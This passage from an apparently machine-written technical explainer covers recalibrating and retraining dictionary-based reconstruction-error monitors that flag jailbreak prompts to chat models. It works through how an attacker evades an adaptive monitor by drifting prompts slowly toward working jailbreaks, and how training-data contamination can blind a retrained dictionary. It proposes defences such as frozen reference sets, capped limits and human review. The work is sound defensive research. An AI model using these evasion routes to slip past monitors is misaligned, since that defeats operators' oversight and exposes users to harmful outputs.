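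Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Block* that the usual way of preparing training text is a problem for chat models. Training code typically joins unrelated documents and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, so a token's activation can depend on text from a different document. The researchers instead fed in one conversation at a time, with the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The log-scaled squared error was 0.65, compared with 5.20 for a baseline. The study has two baselines, ordinary text in blocks and the same chat data in blocks. It is unclear from the abstract which one scored 5.20, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the chat data and how much from keeping conversations whole.

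Training text can come from a service's own field and still differ from what its users write. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, medical dictionaries trained on about 50 million tokens explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance than general ones of the same size. But their training text consisted mostly of exam questions in one uniform layout, which is nothing like what a worried patient types on a phone. An operator using the same method would do better to collect text in the form users send.

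### Recalibrating, extending or retraining

The remedy that needs the least computing is to keep the dictionary and reset the limit using fresh ordinary prompts. Once the prompts are collected, this takes minutes of computing and restores the false alarm rate, but it doesn't restore the detection rate. Suppose ordinary prompts have an average error of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a jailbreak adds 40. A limit of 130 catches 84% of such jailbreaks. After a model update, ordinary prompts average 150 with a standard deviation of 20. Keeping the same false alarm rate now requires a limit of 210, which catches only 16% of jailbreaks if they still add 40.

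Setting a separate limit for each language or task avoids some of this, because English prompts can keep a tight limit even when Russian ones need a loose one. But each group then needs its own reference data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 20 languages need about 20,000 reference prompts in total, and there may not be enough prompts in the rarest languages. Attackers can also translate their jailbreaks into the language with the loosest limit.

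Koriagin and colleagues offer a third option, which leaves the old dictionary alone and trains a small extra one on its errors. The extra dictionary reads the same activation $x$ but learns to predict the error vector instead of $x$. If $\hat{x}$ is the old reconstruction and $\hat{e}$ is the predicted error vector, the monitor's new score is:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

Each extra dictionary had 1,024 features, of which about five were active on a token. On Qwen, the unexplained share fell from 55% to 28% for Russian and from 43% to 28% for chemistry. That matches the share for general web text, which changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. In principle, an operator could then go back to one limit for all three, although equal averages don't guarantee that extreme values are equally rare.

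The extra features take only about 4 million multiplications per activation, but training them took a billion tokens of text from each field, and few businesses have that much Russian customer service text. The larger risk is that the detector will miss jailbreaks. If harmless Russian text uses the same direction as a jailbreak, the extra dictionary learns that direction and the jailbreak's error disappears, as the error for (2,0,2) did when the toy dictionary gained a third feature. The operator can reduce this risk by adding $\hat{e}$ only when the prompt is in Russian.

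Retraining the whole dictionary gives the best fit to new data but the worst fit to old data. When the researchers fine-tuned their Qwen dictionary on United Nations debates, the unexplained share on the debates fell from 31% to 15%. On general text, the unexplained share rose from 28% to 49% and the feature count rose from 50 to 81. An operator who retrained only on last month's traffic could therefore get false alarms on a returning customer's normal prompts. Mixing old data into the training text should help.

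Retraining can start from an existing dictionary. Kissane and colleagues adapted Mistral's base dictionary to the chat model with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training one from scratch. The adapted dictionary's error was 1,189, against 1,054 for the one trained from scratch, with the extreme activations included, so the adaptation fixed most of the problem. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) reuse a dictionary when the new model is larger than the old one. They learn a linear map with a constant shift between the two models' activations, use it to transfer the dictionary's weights, and continue training from there, which can halve the training compute.

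If a dictionary is retrained from scratch, anything built on its individual features has to be redone, including lists of suspicious features, profiles of normal feature activity and human-written labels. Borobia and colleagues trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model from different random starts, and fewer than 4% of the features had a counterpart in the other dictionary under a strict matching rule. An alarm based on the size of the reconstruction error needs only a new threshold.

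None of these studies tested whether an alarm still detects anomalies after the repair. An operator should therefore keep a set of known anomalies and run them through the monitor after every change.

### When the monitor learns the attack

Conditions in factories also change as catalysts age, sensors lose accuracy and cooling water gets colder in winter, so a PCA model fitted in June may raise false alarms by December. Engineers respond with adaptive monitoring, which keeps updating the model of normal operation.

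A moving-window method recalculates everything from the latest readings, such as the last 1,000. A recursive method stores no old readings. It updates its estimate of the mean with each new reading, as an EWMA chart does, and a larger weight $\eta$ on the new reading makes older ones lose influence faster. The same kind of update works for the covariances, which the engineer then uses to recalculate the principal directions and the limits for Q and T².

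Both methods can miss a fault that grows slowly. The fault enters the reference data while it is still too small to raise an alarm, and a slightly larger fault then looks normal by comparison. A monitor that adapts more readily to harmless change is therefore easier for a patient attacker to mislead with gradual changes.

Suppose an attacker opens a business account with a chatbot. At first the account's prompts are ordinary, and their scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The attacker then makes the prompts a little stranger each week, raising the average by 5 each time, and by week 8 the account is sending working jailbreaks. One monitor keeps the original limit of 130, while another resets the account's limit every week to 30 above the previous week's average.

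| Week | Average score | Flagged by frozen limit | Weekly limit | Flagged by weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 0.6% | 130 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 110 | 2% | 135 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 120 | 16% | 145 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 130 | 50% | 155 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 140 | 84% | 165 | 0.6% |

The frozen limit makes the attack obvious by week 4, but the weekly limit always stays 25 points ahead of the attack. Under the weekly limit, if the account sends 1,000 prompts a week, the operator sees about six alarms instead of the normal one, and a busy reviewer could easily dismiss them.

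But a bookshop that gradually moved its customer service from English to Russian could have scores that follow exactly the same path, and the frozen limit would then misclassify 84% of its prompts by week 8. The scores alone are therefore not enough to distinguish the bookshop from the attacker.

Leaving flagged prompts out of the update as a safeguard would make little difference here, because so few are flagged. With them left out, the weekly limit would catch 0.7% instead of 0.6%.

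Slower updates work better. With a recursive update once a week, the limit eventually trails a steady rise of $s$ points a week by $s/\eta$ points. If $s$ is 5 and $\eta$ is 0.25, it trails by 20 points and flags 16% of the attacker's prompts. Waiting four weeks before any data enter the reference set raises the share to 31%. The delay also gives the operator time to discover an attack in some other way and delete its traces. Neither defence stops an attacker who goes slower. At 1 point a week, both flag about as little as the weekly limit did in the table.

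A frozen reference set doesn't have this weakness, because it caps how far the monitor can move in total, regardless of speed. The operator could let the limit adapt freely up to 10 points above its original value and require a person's approval beyond that. The fast attack would reach this cap when the monitor calculated the limit for week 4. The slow attack would reach it when its average reached 111, long before the jailbreaks work. The bookshop's traffic would also reach the cap, and someone would read a few of the prompts and approve the change.

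Another way to use old data is to mix them into every update. If half of the reference data always comes from the original period, the limit in week 8 is 147.5 and flags 23% of the attacker's prompts. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes an attack that uses inputs designed to contaminate an industrial autoencoder, which its operator periodically retrains on a mix of old and new data.

The operator can update either the error limit or the dictionary itself, but updating the dictionary is much riskier. Anyone can see how far the limit has moved because it is one number, while the changes in a retrained dictionary are spread across millions of weights and hard to see. Very little contamination in the training data may be enough for the dictionary to learn the anomaly, as with Antoun and colleagues' trigger features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar deliberately included 1% of text from research on misaligned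 models in their training mix. That is reasonable for studying safety features, but an error alarm built on the same dictionary might be less sensitive to such text.

It therefore seems sensible to adjust limits often and retrain rarely. Before switching to a retrained dictionary, the operator could run both the old and new ones on recent prompts and sort the prompts by how much their error fell. The prompts with the largest drops are those the new dictionary has learned to treat as normal. If these are Russian book orders, the update has worked as intended, but if they are role-playing prompts from a single account, a person should review them before the operator retires the old dictionary.

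This review works only when the danger is visible in the text. For threats such as a backdoor triggered by an ordinary biography, the operator would need to keep training data from before the attacker could have reached the service, and accept more false alarms as those data age. The operator should archive prompts instead of activations, because a new model produces different activations for the same text. After each model update, the operator can rerun the archived prompts and set a new limit without using any recent traffic.
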